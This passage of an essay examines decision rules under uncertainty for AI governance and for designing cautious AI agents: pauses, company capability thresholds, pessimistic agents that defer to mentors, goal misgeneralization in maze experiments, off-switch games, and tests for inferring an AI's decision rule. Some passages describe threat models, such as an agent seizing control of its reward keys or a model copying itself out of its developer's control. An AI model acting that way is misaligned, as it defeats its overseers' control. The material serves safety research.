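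The argument also depends on the first failure largely determining the outcome. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that you should save the village, but they think AI is different because the later disasters are not certain. A small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one, and AI that looks safe might attract investment and bring the larger one sooner.

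Both effects are possible, but the argument holds only if both are strong. A climber without chalk stays near the ground however often she tries, so each fall is minor. AI without safety measures stays weak only if its failures stop people from improving it. If developers keep improving it despite those failures, the later failures will be large anyway, and safety measures would at least have prevented some of the earlier ones.

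Cappelen and colleagues also concede that if there is a maximum to the damage a fall can do, the argument no longer applies above the height at which any fall is fatal. And they accept that some measures might be a very good idea because they resemble handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up but also let her slow her fall.

They mention, but don't examine, the reply that nobody can assign probabilities to such events. This reply wouldn't refute the argument, because an agent without probabilities could reach the same conclusion through maximin. If an early failure would be limited and safety measures might only delay a much larger one, the worst outcome with the measures is worse than the worst outcome without them. But the agent might be unable to rule out a state in which the large failure comes first without the measures. Adding that state makes the worst outcomes equal, so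 maximin no longer counts against the measures.

Even if the argument succeeds, it isn't a reason to build AI carelessly. The climber would do better to come down. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the argument's possible consequences, so it may support a pause better than it supports doing without safety measures.

### Risks that grow in small steps

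A pause or a ban is one of several ways in which humanity might survive AI. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and John Hawthorne, divides these into four stories. Technical obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Society might ban the research. Powerful systems might have aims compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable those that don't. AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. If each has an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 1/16, or about 6 per cent.

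Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects that the list may be incomplete. For instance, many superhuman systems might exist and keep each other in check. A fifth story with an even chance of failing would halve the estimate to about 3 per cent. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt it is far off. A list of the obvious reasons for staying away is usually enough to predict whether a friend will come to a party. But we know those reasons from experience of many parties, and we have no such experience of the arrival of superhuman AI.

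The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts that careful thought about risk would produce a ban. Under the precautionary principle, decision-makers should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh argues in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that the principle's support for a ban depends on whether they judge one decision or a whole series. Suppose each new system adds a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe and the principle forbids risks above 5 per cent. Each system alone is far below the limit, and its benefits may even make it wrong to hold it back. But a hundred such systems exceed the limit, with a combined risk of about 9.5 per cent. The principle doesn't specify which calculation to use, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to prefer judging one decision at a time.

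The remaining hope is that an accident will shock people into a ban. Vredenburgh thinks this is a poor plan, because the accident would have to be severe enough to change policy without being a catastrophe itself. Some dangers also give no such warning. Banks ran down their cash reserves for years before the financial crisis, and the system withstood shocks until it was close to collapse. And a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using the victims as a means to an end.

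Cappelen and colleagues reply that a decision-maker who looks ahead would count future risks as well as this year's. Each year of development makes society more dependent on AI and a later ban harder, so continuing this year also raises future risks. They add that the total risk must pass the limit at some point, even if nobody can tell when. They agree with her about the politics, and note that a European ban would do little if the United States and China kept developing AI.

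This shows that an ideal version of the principle would eventually require a ban. A real official still has to know when to act. She could set a limit on total risk in advance and refuse the step that would exceed it, but only if she had a probability for each step. Otherwise, she needs a signal she can observe.

### Plans for many possible futures

Robust decision-making tries to identify warning signs without forecasting. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends it for AI governance. Analysts test each of several candidate policies in hundreds of plausible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then change the policy or choose a warning sign at which officials would switch to another. People who disagree about which future is likely can still use the same tests.

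A third act in the original table is a small example of this idea. The developer proceeds, but the government prepares to stop it if something goes wrong.

| | Unsafe AI | Safe AI | A careless rival overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | 50 | −20 |
| Pause | 20 | 30 | −100 |
| Proceed, prepared to stop | −30 | 45 | −25 |

If outcomes of −30 or better are tolerable, only the new act has a tolerable outcome in every state. Its worst outcome is also better than any other act's, and it has the smallest maximum regret (50) and the highest average outcome (−3.3). It ranks first under the Hurwicz rule unless α is above about 0.93.

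The analysts still have to decide what is tolerable and which futures to include. Counting the futures in which a policy does well has the same problem as the Laplace rule, because a hundred variations on the rival scenario will outweigh ten variations on the unsafe-system scenario. The number of variations matters less if the analysts examine why a policy fails instead of counting how often it fails.

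Mengesha believes that preventing disasters is still the best investment by expected value, but that even 99 per cent reliability would leave some failures to deal with. He therefore proposes a public register of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in each one, and the register's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between their plans.

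Winter and Bullock's proposal is close to the new row in the table. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. Companies would report on their most advanced models, auditors would check the reports, and the law would protect employees who disclose serious dangers. Regulators could also update their definitions as the technology changes. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

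Winter and Bullock reject the strictest form of the precautionary principle because regulation can do more harm than the risk it addresses. They prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is less reassuring about a technology that could end society, because only a society that survived could look back on it. Winter and Bullock defend the spending by arguing that even a 5 per cent chance of improving the transition to very powerful AI would justify the cost. This is an expected-utility argument, so the plan still relies partly on probabilities.

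It also depends on a warning arriving before the damage. The −30 in the table applies only if officials notice the danger and can stop the system. Otherwise the outcome is −100, and the new act's payoffs become (−100, 45, −25). Plain proceeding then weakly dominates it. Society's growing dependence on AI could also make it impossible to stop. A pause preserves the option of building the system later, so wanting to keep options open doesn't favour the new act over a pause, or the reverse. Winter and Bullock reply that a moratorium has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and that its supporters should back preparation in the meantime.

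### Acting on what tests cannot rule out

Several AI companies already have rules that take effect when a warning sign appears. As Mengesha describes them, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" categories and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels all tie stricter safeguards to what a model can do. The companies can apply these rules without knowing how likely anyone is to misuse the model.

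Some developers have acted before they knew that a model had reached the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer clearly rule that out as it had for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

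This practice resembles maximin because a bad state affects the decision as long as it remains possible, however unlikely it may be. It is also close to the wording of Buchak's strong precautionary principle, and it puts the burden of proof where Price wants it. But maximin might demand more. Here is another table with invented payoffs:

| | Dangerous capability | No dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
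| Release without safeguards | −100 | 20 |
| Release with safeguards | −10 | 18 |
| Withhold the model | 0 | 0 |

If the only question is whether to add safeguards, maximin recommends adding them. But safeguards can fail, so if withholding the model is also an option, maximin recommends withholding it. Minimax regret and the Laplace rule both recommend release with safeguards, which is what the companies did. Expected utility also recommends this for anyone who puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 10 per cent. So many rules favour safeguards with small downsides that a company's decision to add them is weak evidence of which rule it follows.

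"Rule out" can't be meant literally either, because no finite set of tests proves that a model lacks a capability. A company that clears a model has decided that the remaining possibility is too remote to matter. That is a rough judgement of probability, like Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible. Maximin has no such cut-off and would apply to any harmful state on the list, however remote.

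The companies' lists also have no explicit trigger, according to Mengesha, for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, or for serious psychological harm to vulnerable users. A company could follow its policy exactly and still have no planned response to either.

Rivals complicate this decision, as they did the decision about a pause. Mengesha reports that Anthropic has allowed for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them, which he regards as a relaxation of its commitments. Maximin would permit lowering them if a rival's unprotected model could do the same damage anyway, because one company's safeguards would not improve the worst outcome. But safeguards that stop even some attacks would still reduce the expected harm.

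## Can an AI agent be designed to follow such a rule?

When a company adds safeguards as a precaution, its staff apply the decision rule. Engineers could instead design the AI system to apply the rule itself. Most research on this concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns a policy that determines its action in every situation.

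Such an agent starts out ignorant of its environment and usually learns by experimenting, which is dangerous when some mistakes are permanent. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that to be sure of learning the best policy in any environment, an agent must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

### Assuming the worst among plausible models

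Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that avoids this by being pessimistic. The agent has a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any action. It gives every model a probability and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. At each step, it takes the most probable models in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, β. It then chooses the policy π with the highest value of

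min over models ν in the set of V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the expected future reward of the policy if the model is correct. This is maxmin expected utility, except that the agent derives the set from its own probabilities and drops the least likely models.

A small example with invented numbers shows what β does. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

| | Model 1 (60%) | Model 2 (30%) | Model 3 (7%) | Model 4 (3%) |
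|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| New plan | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

If β is 0.8, the agent considers the first two models and chooses the new plan, which yields at least 0.7. If β is 0.95, it also considers the third model and chooses the familiar plan. If β is 0.98, it considers all four, and both plans have a worst case of 0. The agent then hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person or another program that the designers know to be safe.

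The agent also defers to the mentor in less extreme cases. It samples one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. In unfamiliar situations the plausible models disagree, so the worst case tends to be low and the agent tends to ask for help.

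Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove that, for any event that has never happened before and is below a chosen level of computational complexity, the designers can set β so that the agent will almost certainly not cause it unless the mentor has already done so. The designers don't have to define the event. They need only an upper limit on how hard it is to compute whether a description of it is true. Cohen's 2020 forum post of the same title gives the example "everyone is probably about to be dead".

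The safety result works roughly as follows. For each such event, the collection includes a model that matches the true environment until the event happens and predicts zero reward from then on. Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish this model from the true one, so its probability never becomes negligible compared with the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always takes this model into account and expects no reward from any plan that would cause the event.

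Cohen's post also describes an agent in Oxford that considers two explanations of its rewards. The first is that they depend on how satisfied its operators are, and the second is that they depend on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that gave enough weight to the second explanation would take over the world, if it could, to control those keys. A pessimistic agent that still considered the first explanation would expect a takeover to displease the operators, so it would do what satisfies them and let them press the keys.

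The proofs assume the true environment is among the agent's models. This is a mild assumption if the models include every environment a computer could simulate, but then no real machine could come close to doing the calculations. Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with a second program, an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits past observations and in which the agent's plan would do badly. He admits any workable approximation might lose the safety guarantee.

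The guarantee also may not cover an action that leads to a disaster years later. "Taking an action that eventually causes the disaster" is a separate event from the disaster itself, and it may be too complex for the chosen limit. Raising the limit to include more complex events requires a higher β. Cohen doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that was clearly safe. The AI researcher Rohin Shah commented on the post that such an agent might always defer to its mentor.

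### Caution from an ordinary prior

Ebtekar and Cohen get similar behaviour without a worst-case rule. Their agent maximises expected reward using a single probability distribution over environments. The rewards it receives lie between 0 and 1, but it initially assigns some probability to rewards as low as −L, where L is large.

Suppose a familiar plan is worth 0.9, and an unfamiliar one is worth 1 with 98 per cent probability and the lowest possible reward otherwise. If the lowest reward is 0, the unfamiliar plan is worth 0.98 and the agent tries it. If the lowest reward is −100, the unfamiliar plan is worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02 and the agent chooses the familiar one. Long experience of good rewards makes the agent confident in familiar situations, so the "golden handcuffs" make it cautious only in new ones. If its best plan is worth −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

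The mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. In the long run, the agent does about as well as the best of them at nearly every step. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. Cohen and Hutter proved no such rate, and their result covers only one mentor. The newer agent also never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has done so.

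An agent can therefore be very cautious about the unknown and still maximise expected utility. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast this with maxmin rules that use several distributions. But the designers must still choose how cautious the agent should be, now through L instead of β. A larger L makes the agent more reluctant to try anything new. Parts of the bound on how much worse it does than its mentors also grow at least as fast as L².

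Harmless moments can count as new too. Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by the length of the shortest computable test that distinguishes the present moment from every earlier one. "This is the millionth step" is a short test, so if L is large enough, a mentor has to act at that step even if nothing unusual is happening.

Other researchers measure novelty by how much a situation differs from earlier ones. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these payoffs is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it can learn only by asking a mentor what to do. The analysis assumes that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025)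 uses a measure of distance between situations. Its agent performs nearly as well as its mentor and gradually stops needing help, even if some errors are permanent.

These assumptions are easier to picture than a collection of all computable worlds, but they need a good measure of similarity. Two computer commands can differ by one character and have different effects, so an agent that compared commands by their spelling would misjudge when to ask for help.

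### Training against the largest regret

Designers can also use a decision rule during training without making the agent itself calculate worst cases. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* to address goal misgeneralization. An agent with this fault stays competent in new situations but acts as if it had a goal its designers didn't intend.

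In the main example, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so the mouse could learn either to look for the cheese or to go to the corner. Both policies work in most training mazes, but a mouse that has learned to go to the corner will run confidently past cheese that is anywhere else.

Standard training maximises the average reward over the training mazes. Suppose the mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of these mazes. If every maze can be solved, a perfect mouse averages 1 and a mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99. Real training finds a policy that is only approximately best, so if it tolerates a shortfall of 0.01, it can stop at the mouse that always goes to the corner. If the cheese is away from the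 corner in nearly every maze after training, this mouse fails nearly every time.

Minimax expected regret gives the rare mazes more weight. Here a policy's regret in a maze is how far its expected reward falls short of the best policy's. An adversary chooses the mazes with the highest regret, and training minimizes that regret. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of up to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

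Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax regret solution is also within ε of the best average reward for any mix of mazes from the same collection. The proof assumes the agent can see the whole maze. A policy can then act optimally in each maze, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore on average. If the agent can see only part of its surroundings, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee is weaker.

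Maximin would be a poorer choice here than minimax regret, for the reason Anderson and Zachary gave in the context of planning. If one maze has no route to the cheese, every policy has the same worst case, so maximin can't distinguish between them. That maze adds no regret, because no policy could do better in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training to maximize worst-case reward can allow goal misgeneralization when some situations offer little reward under any policy.

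### The maze experiments

The experiments used three kinds of maze. In the first, the mouse could confuse the cheese with the corner, and in the second, with a dish that usually lay in the same place as the cheese. In the third, the mouse collected keys and used them to open chests for a reward. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good policy. The test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that kept collecting keys wasted time.

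The researchers varied the share of training mazes in which the right and wrong goals called for different behaviour from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and also tried 0 and 100 per cent. With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes unless this share was around 10 per cent. In the dish mazes, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

They compared this with two methods that train on mazes with high estimated regret. Prioritized level replay stores such mazes and reuses them. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored mazes. In the corner mazes, every version of these methods learned the right goal when the share was 1 per cent, and some did so at lower shares.

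The results depended heavily on how well the program could estimate regret, which requires an estimate of the best possible score in each maze. One version calculated this score exactly, using an algorithm written for these mazes, and with it ACCEL learned the right goal in all three kinds of maze at every share above zero. The other version used the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the maze, which is the kind of estimate available for most real problems.

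With the second kind of estimate, ACCEL did worse in the key mazes than ordinary training. The agent seldom got a high score by chance in mazes with few chests, so the program underestimated the best possible score in them and therefore the agent's regret. The adversary then chose the wrong mazes, and its greater freedom to change them seems to have made the problem worse.

Every method that used regret failed in at least one setting to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret, though ACCEL with exact scores failed only when none of the training mazes were revealing. When revealing mazes were very rare, the adversary had few or none to select. In the main experiments, ACCEL couldn't change an ordinary maze into a revealing one. When the researchers allowed such changes, it could learn the right goal even if the original training mazes included no revealing ones.

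The method thus protects against rare situations that the adversary can find or construct, but only if the reward is correct in those situations. If the designers accidentally rewarded the mouse for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, minimax regret would train it to go to the corner. Goals for real systems are hardest to specify in the unusual cases that the adversary searches for.

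### Hypotheses that stop predicting

The theory behind the pessimistic agents starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, gives simpler programs more weight, and maximises its expected total reward. No computer can run it, but theorists use it to study what a very capable agent would do.

Some of these programs make predictions for a while and then stop. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI can't leave them out. Suppose a hypothesis gives a 40 per cent chance that a lamp will come on next and a 40 per cent chance that it will stay off. The remaining 20 per cent isn't assigned to anything.

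Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare two readings of this missing probability. The usual reading is that the agent has a 20 per cent chance of dying, after which nothing more happens to it. The other is that the agent knows nothing about how to divide the 20 per cent, so the chance that the lamp comes on is anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent. In Dempster-Shafer terms, "on" has a Belief of 0.4 and a Plausibility of 0.6.

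On the second reading, the agent has a set of probabilities and needs a rule for using it. Wyeth and Hutter calculate the value of a policy with a Choquet integral, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1. For hypotheses of this kind, the integral equals the lowest expected utility over the set, so the agent follows maxmin expected utility.

The two readings agree if the lowest possible reward is 0. In that case, the worst outcome after the last prediction is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. So the standard version of AIXI already behaves like a maxmin agent, although nobody designed it to.

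They can disagree if the lowest reward isn't 0, as in one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50 per cent chance that the predictions end before the reward is paid. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The table gives the value of always taking the same action.

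| | Death | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the end of the predictions means death, the agent should take action 1. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, which is at least as much as action 1 gives, so the agent should take action 2. But if −100 were also a possible reward, action 2 would be worth −66 under the ignorance interpretation. The agent's caution depends on the worst reward it treats as possible, which is also how the golden handcuffs work. Ebtekar and Cohen mention a version of their agent that assigns −L whenever a hypothesis stops predicting, and they note that it calculates value in the same way.

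Under the death reading, an agent whose rewards are all negative prefers to die, because death is worth 0. Under the ignorance reading with the worst-case rule, it has no such reason to prefer death, because what follows might be the lowest reward forever.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death, but they say that interpreting it as ignorance doesn't justify assuming the worst either. The agent could instead ignore hypotheses that have stopped predicting and rescale the others so that their probabilities add up to 1. A computer can approximate the worst-case value from below under fairly general conditions, which is a technical advantage, but this doesn't make AIXI practical.

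Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's research programme, infra-Bayesianism, applies the worst-case idea more widely. Its agent plans for the worst case over a set of environments, so a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. This addresses a weakness in Cohen and Hutter's assumption that one of the agent's models is exactly right. A real agent is much smaller than its world and can't contain a complete model of it. But worst-case planning still comes with no guarantee unless the true environment fits one of these partial descriptions.

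### When should a machine defer?

An agent with a mentor is useful only if it hands over control at the right times. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models this as a game between a machine and a person, building on the "off-switch game" of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The machine has identified a possible action. It can take the action at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then allows the action or switches the machine off. The machine's only aim is to satisfy her preferences, which it must infer from her past choices.

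Suppose the machine thinks its proposal is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0. Deferring has an expected value of 5, because she will allow the proposal if it is good and stop it if it is bad. If she makes the wrong decision one time in five, deferring is still worth 3. But if the machine is certain that the proposal is worth 10 to her, and she still makes the wrong decision one time in five, it has no reason to let her check, because acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth only 8.

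So far, the person has been able to compare any two options. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a person who has a separate utility function for each of several standards, such as cost and fairness. She considers one option better than another only if it does better on the standards taken together and the standards don't conflict. This resembles the unanimity rule for sets of probabilities, but with several utility functions instead of several probability assignments.

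Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and usually require people to pick one. A person who can't compare the answers may pick the first today and the second tomorrow. A machine built to assume she has a single utility function will treat this inconsistency as error. If the machine is also certain about her preferences, it will never defer to her, even though she has made no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to report that two options are incomparable.

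They then give these results for deferring:

| | Machine certain of her preferences | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person makes no errors | never dominated | never dominated |
| Person sometimes errs | always dominated | depends on the case |

Benavoli and colleagues add that the results hold only when one option, acting or doing nothing, is better than the other. Otherwise, acting can have a higher expected value than deferring to a person who makes no errors. Suppose options are judged on two standards, doing nothing is worth 0 on each, and the machine assigns equal probability to its proposal being worth (3, −1) or (−1, 3). A person who allows a proposal only if it is better on both standards will refuse it in either case, so deferring is worth (0, 0). Acting has an expected value of (1, 1), which is higher on both standards.

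The case for deferring also depends on whether asking takes up the person's time. If it does, a machine that is certain of her preferences never defers, even if she makes no errors. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned from 30 error-prone choices. Machines that used only a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, while those that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. But every simulated machine had the person's satisfaction as its only goal, and giving a real system that goal is a separate problem.

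### The cost of caution

A worst-case agent may do nothing useful, like the simulated agent that never tried a project and so never learned anything. A mentor can supply the missing experience, but may have to choose many of the agent's actions. In Ebtekar and Cohen's proof, the chance of starting a period of random supervision falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of steps, while the periods get longer. Under this schedule, if the agent discounts future rewards by 1 per cent per step, mentors choose about 70 per cent of actions around the millionth step and 26 per cent around the billionth. A schedule with less supervision might work in practice, but it would need its own proof.

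The agent is also guaranteed only to do at least about as well as its mentors. That may be enough for driving a car, which people already do fairly safely. It is less helpful for a task such as designing a new drug, where people would use an advanced agent because nobody knows how to do the task well. Going beyond the mentors' experience requires doing something new, which the agent's pessimism discourages.

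A second difficulty is that the worst case depends on which models the agent includes. If it leaves out a model in which a plan is disastrous, it may follow that plan. If it includes a model in which everything is disastrous, as in the fourth column of the earlier table, every plan has the same worst case and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. The threshold β is a compromise between these errors, much like Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible. Minimax regret avoids the second error, but it requires an estimate of the best achievable result, and in the key mazes a poor estimate made training worse.

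Finally, Cohen and Hutter's safety result covers events that the agent's own actions cause, but not disasters that it fails to prevent. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and has never seen its mentor open the emergency valve. If pressure builds up, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave the valve to the mentor because opening it would be unprecedented, and the plant may explode if the mentor is asleep.

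Benavoli and colleagues discuss a similar case, an aircraft's autopilot. Switching it off is safe because a qualified pilot is on board. Where no qualified person is available, they want the surrounding system to bring the machine to a safe state. Designers therefore have to make stopping safe before they treat it as the cautious choice. For an agent that controls a power grid or a patient's breathing, this may be as hard as making the agent itself safe.

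## How could one tell which rule an AI system follows?

Designers who build a rule into an agent know which one it follows. But most AI systems learn how to choose during training, so a tester has to infer the rule from what the system does. The agent that finds the unfamiliar command "tidy" on a company's server and asks an engineer instead of running it could be following any of several rules. Suppose running the command is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it destroys something, and asking is worth 6 either way. Maximin, minimax regret and the Laplace rule all recommend asking, and so does the Hurwicz rule if α is below 0.6.

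An agent that follows none of these rules could also ask. It may maximise expected utility and think the command has only a 30 per cent chance of working. It may put that chance at 70 per cent but give extra weight to bad outcomes, like Buchak's cautious agent with R(p) = p². Or training may have given it a habit of asking, whatever the payoffs. Three changes to the problem separate these explanations:

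| | Original problem | Success worth 30 | Records show a 70% chance of success | Asking worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, used only when the odds are unknown | ask | ask | run | run |
| Expected utility, 30% chance of success | ask | run | run | run |
| Cautious about risk, 70% chance of success | ask | run | ask | run |
| Habit of asking | ask | ask | ask | ask |

An agent that asks because it expects failure will stop asking when it becomes confident, rightly or wrongly, while one that asks out of habit will still ask when a disk is about to fill up and any delay is worse than a mistake.

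### Problems on which the rules disagree

To tell the rules apart, a tester needs a problem in which they recommend different acts. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two agree only in special cases. A tester can easily create a case where they agree by accident. If the best available payoff is the same in every state, an act's largest regret is that payoff minus the act's worst outcome, so the two rules always agree. This happens whenever all the acts are bets with the same prize and each state has at least one winning bet.

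The four-act table avoids the problem, and each rule picks a different row.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | Picked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Laplace |
| a₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | maximin |
| a₃ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Hurwicz, if α is above 1/4 |
| a₄ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | minimax regret |

One answer still has several possible explanations. A system that picks a₂ may follow the Hurwicz rule with a small α, or it may maximise expected utility and treat s₃ and s₄ as likely. Picking a₄ is more informative, because no probabilities make a₄ the only best act.

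A full ranking of the acts gives the tester more information than the top choice alone. In an example from *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), maximin ranks first the act that minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.5 both rank last. In the four-act table, a ranking also narrows the range of possible values for α. A system that follows the Hurwicz rule ranks a₃ above a₂ if α is over 1/4, a₄ above a₂ if it is over 1/3, and a₁ above a₂ if it is over 1/2.

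### Follow-up tests

The tester can then alter the table and see whether the choice changes. The last column is for a system that maximises expected utility and gives the four states probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4.

| | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz, α = 0.4 | Laplace | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | a₂ | a₄ | a₃ | a₁ | a₂ |
| Add a₅, which pays (0, 2, 0, 0) | a₂ | a₄ | a₃ | a₁ | a₂ |
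| Add a₆, which pays (4, 0, 0, −1) | a₂ | a₁ | a₃ | a₁ | a₂ |
| Duplicate s₂ | a₂ | a₄ | a₃ | a₃ | a₂ |
| Add 2 to every payoff in s₃ and 1 in s₄ | a₁ | a₄ | a₁ | a₁ | a₂ |

Adding a₆ changes the choice only under minimax regret. a₅ is a useful control because it isn't the best act in any state, so adding it doesn't change the choice under any of the rules. If a system changes its choice when a₅ is added, it is reacting to the longer menu, not to regret. A switch after a₆ is added doesn't prove that the system follows minimax regret, because *Maximin Safety* (2015) describes another rule whose values depend on the menu.

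Duplicating a state can change only the Laplace rule's choice. Gustafsson gives a simpler pair of acts for this, with payoffs (8, 2) and (1, 7). All four rules prefer the first act. When the second state is listed twice, the averages become 4 and 5, so the Laplace rule switches to the second act while the other three still prefer the first. The tester has to tell the system that the two new states are parts of the old one, or it could reasonably treat the extra column as new information.

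The last row tests Milnor's bonus condition and also distinguishes maximin from pessimistic beliefs. The bonus guarantees that a₁ yields at least 2, so a system that follows maximin switches to a₁, while one that believes s₃ and s₄ are likely stays with a₂.

A choice involving a weakly dominated act is harder to interpret. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule both rank (0, 4, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 0, 3) equally, so a system following either rule could choose either act. The tester can break the tie by adding 0.1 to every payoff of the first act. Under maximin and the Hurwicz rule, the system should now choose (0.1, 4.1, 0.1, 0.1), while minimax regret and the Laplace rule still favour (3, 4, 0, 3) by a wide margin. All the rules reject a strictly dominated act, so a system that picks one has probably misread the table.

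Swapping labels should make no difference under any of the rules, so a system that prefers whichever act comes first isn't following any of them. A separate test is to exchange the payoffs of two states while leaving their descriptions alone, which shows whether the system treats one state as more likely than the other.

Finally, the tester can keep the payoffs and change the story, so that the acts become crops and the states become pests. A system that follows one rule should still choose the same row of the payoff table. Schwarz's plastic bag makes a good test outside the usual settings, but a system might refuse the deal because its developer trained it to turn down gambling, not because it follows maximin. The tester could say that the deal stands unless the system cancels it. A system that follows maximin would still cancel, while one that merely avoids getting involved would let the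 deal stand.

### Why an urn test needs both colours

Tests for ambiguity aversion often use two urns. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holds 100 red or black balls in an unknown proportion. The model first chooses an urn for a bet that pays $20 on red, then chooses again for a bet that pays $20 on black.

Choosing the known urn when red wins does not by itself show ambiguity aversion. The model may think the unknown urn has 40 red balls, which would give it a 40 per cent chance of red there and 50 per cent in the known urn. But the unknown urn would then offer a 60 per cent chance of black, so the model should switch to it when black wins. Choosing the known urn both times does show ambiguity aversion, because no single probability assignment can explain it. The chances of red and of black in the unknown urn would both have to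 be below one half, but they must add up to 1.

According to a passage by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), most people are indifferent between red and black within each urn, which suggests that they put both chances at one half, yet many prefer the known urn. A model that picks the known urn for both colours, however, might be indifferent between the urns and pick the known one twice just to give an answer. Raising the prize on the unknown urn to $21 removes this possibility. Whatever the model believes about the unknown urn, it must give at least one colour an even chance or better, so a model that maximises expected utility must choose that urn for at least one colour.

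*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) scores ambiguity aversion by how often a model picks the known urn. Such a score measures ambiguity aversion only if the tester varies the winning colour and compares the answers.

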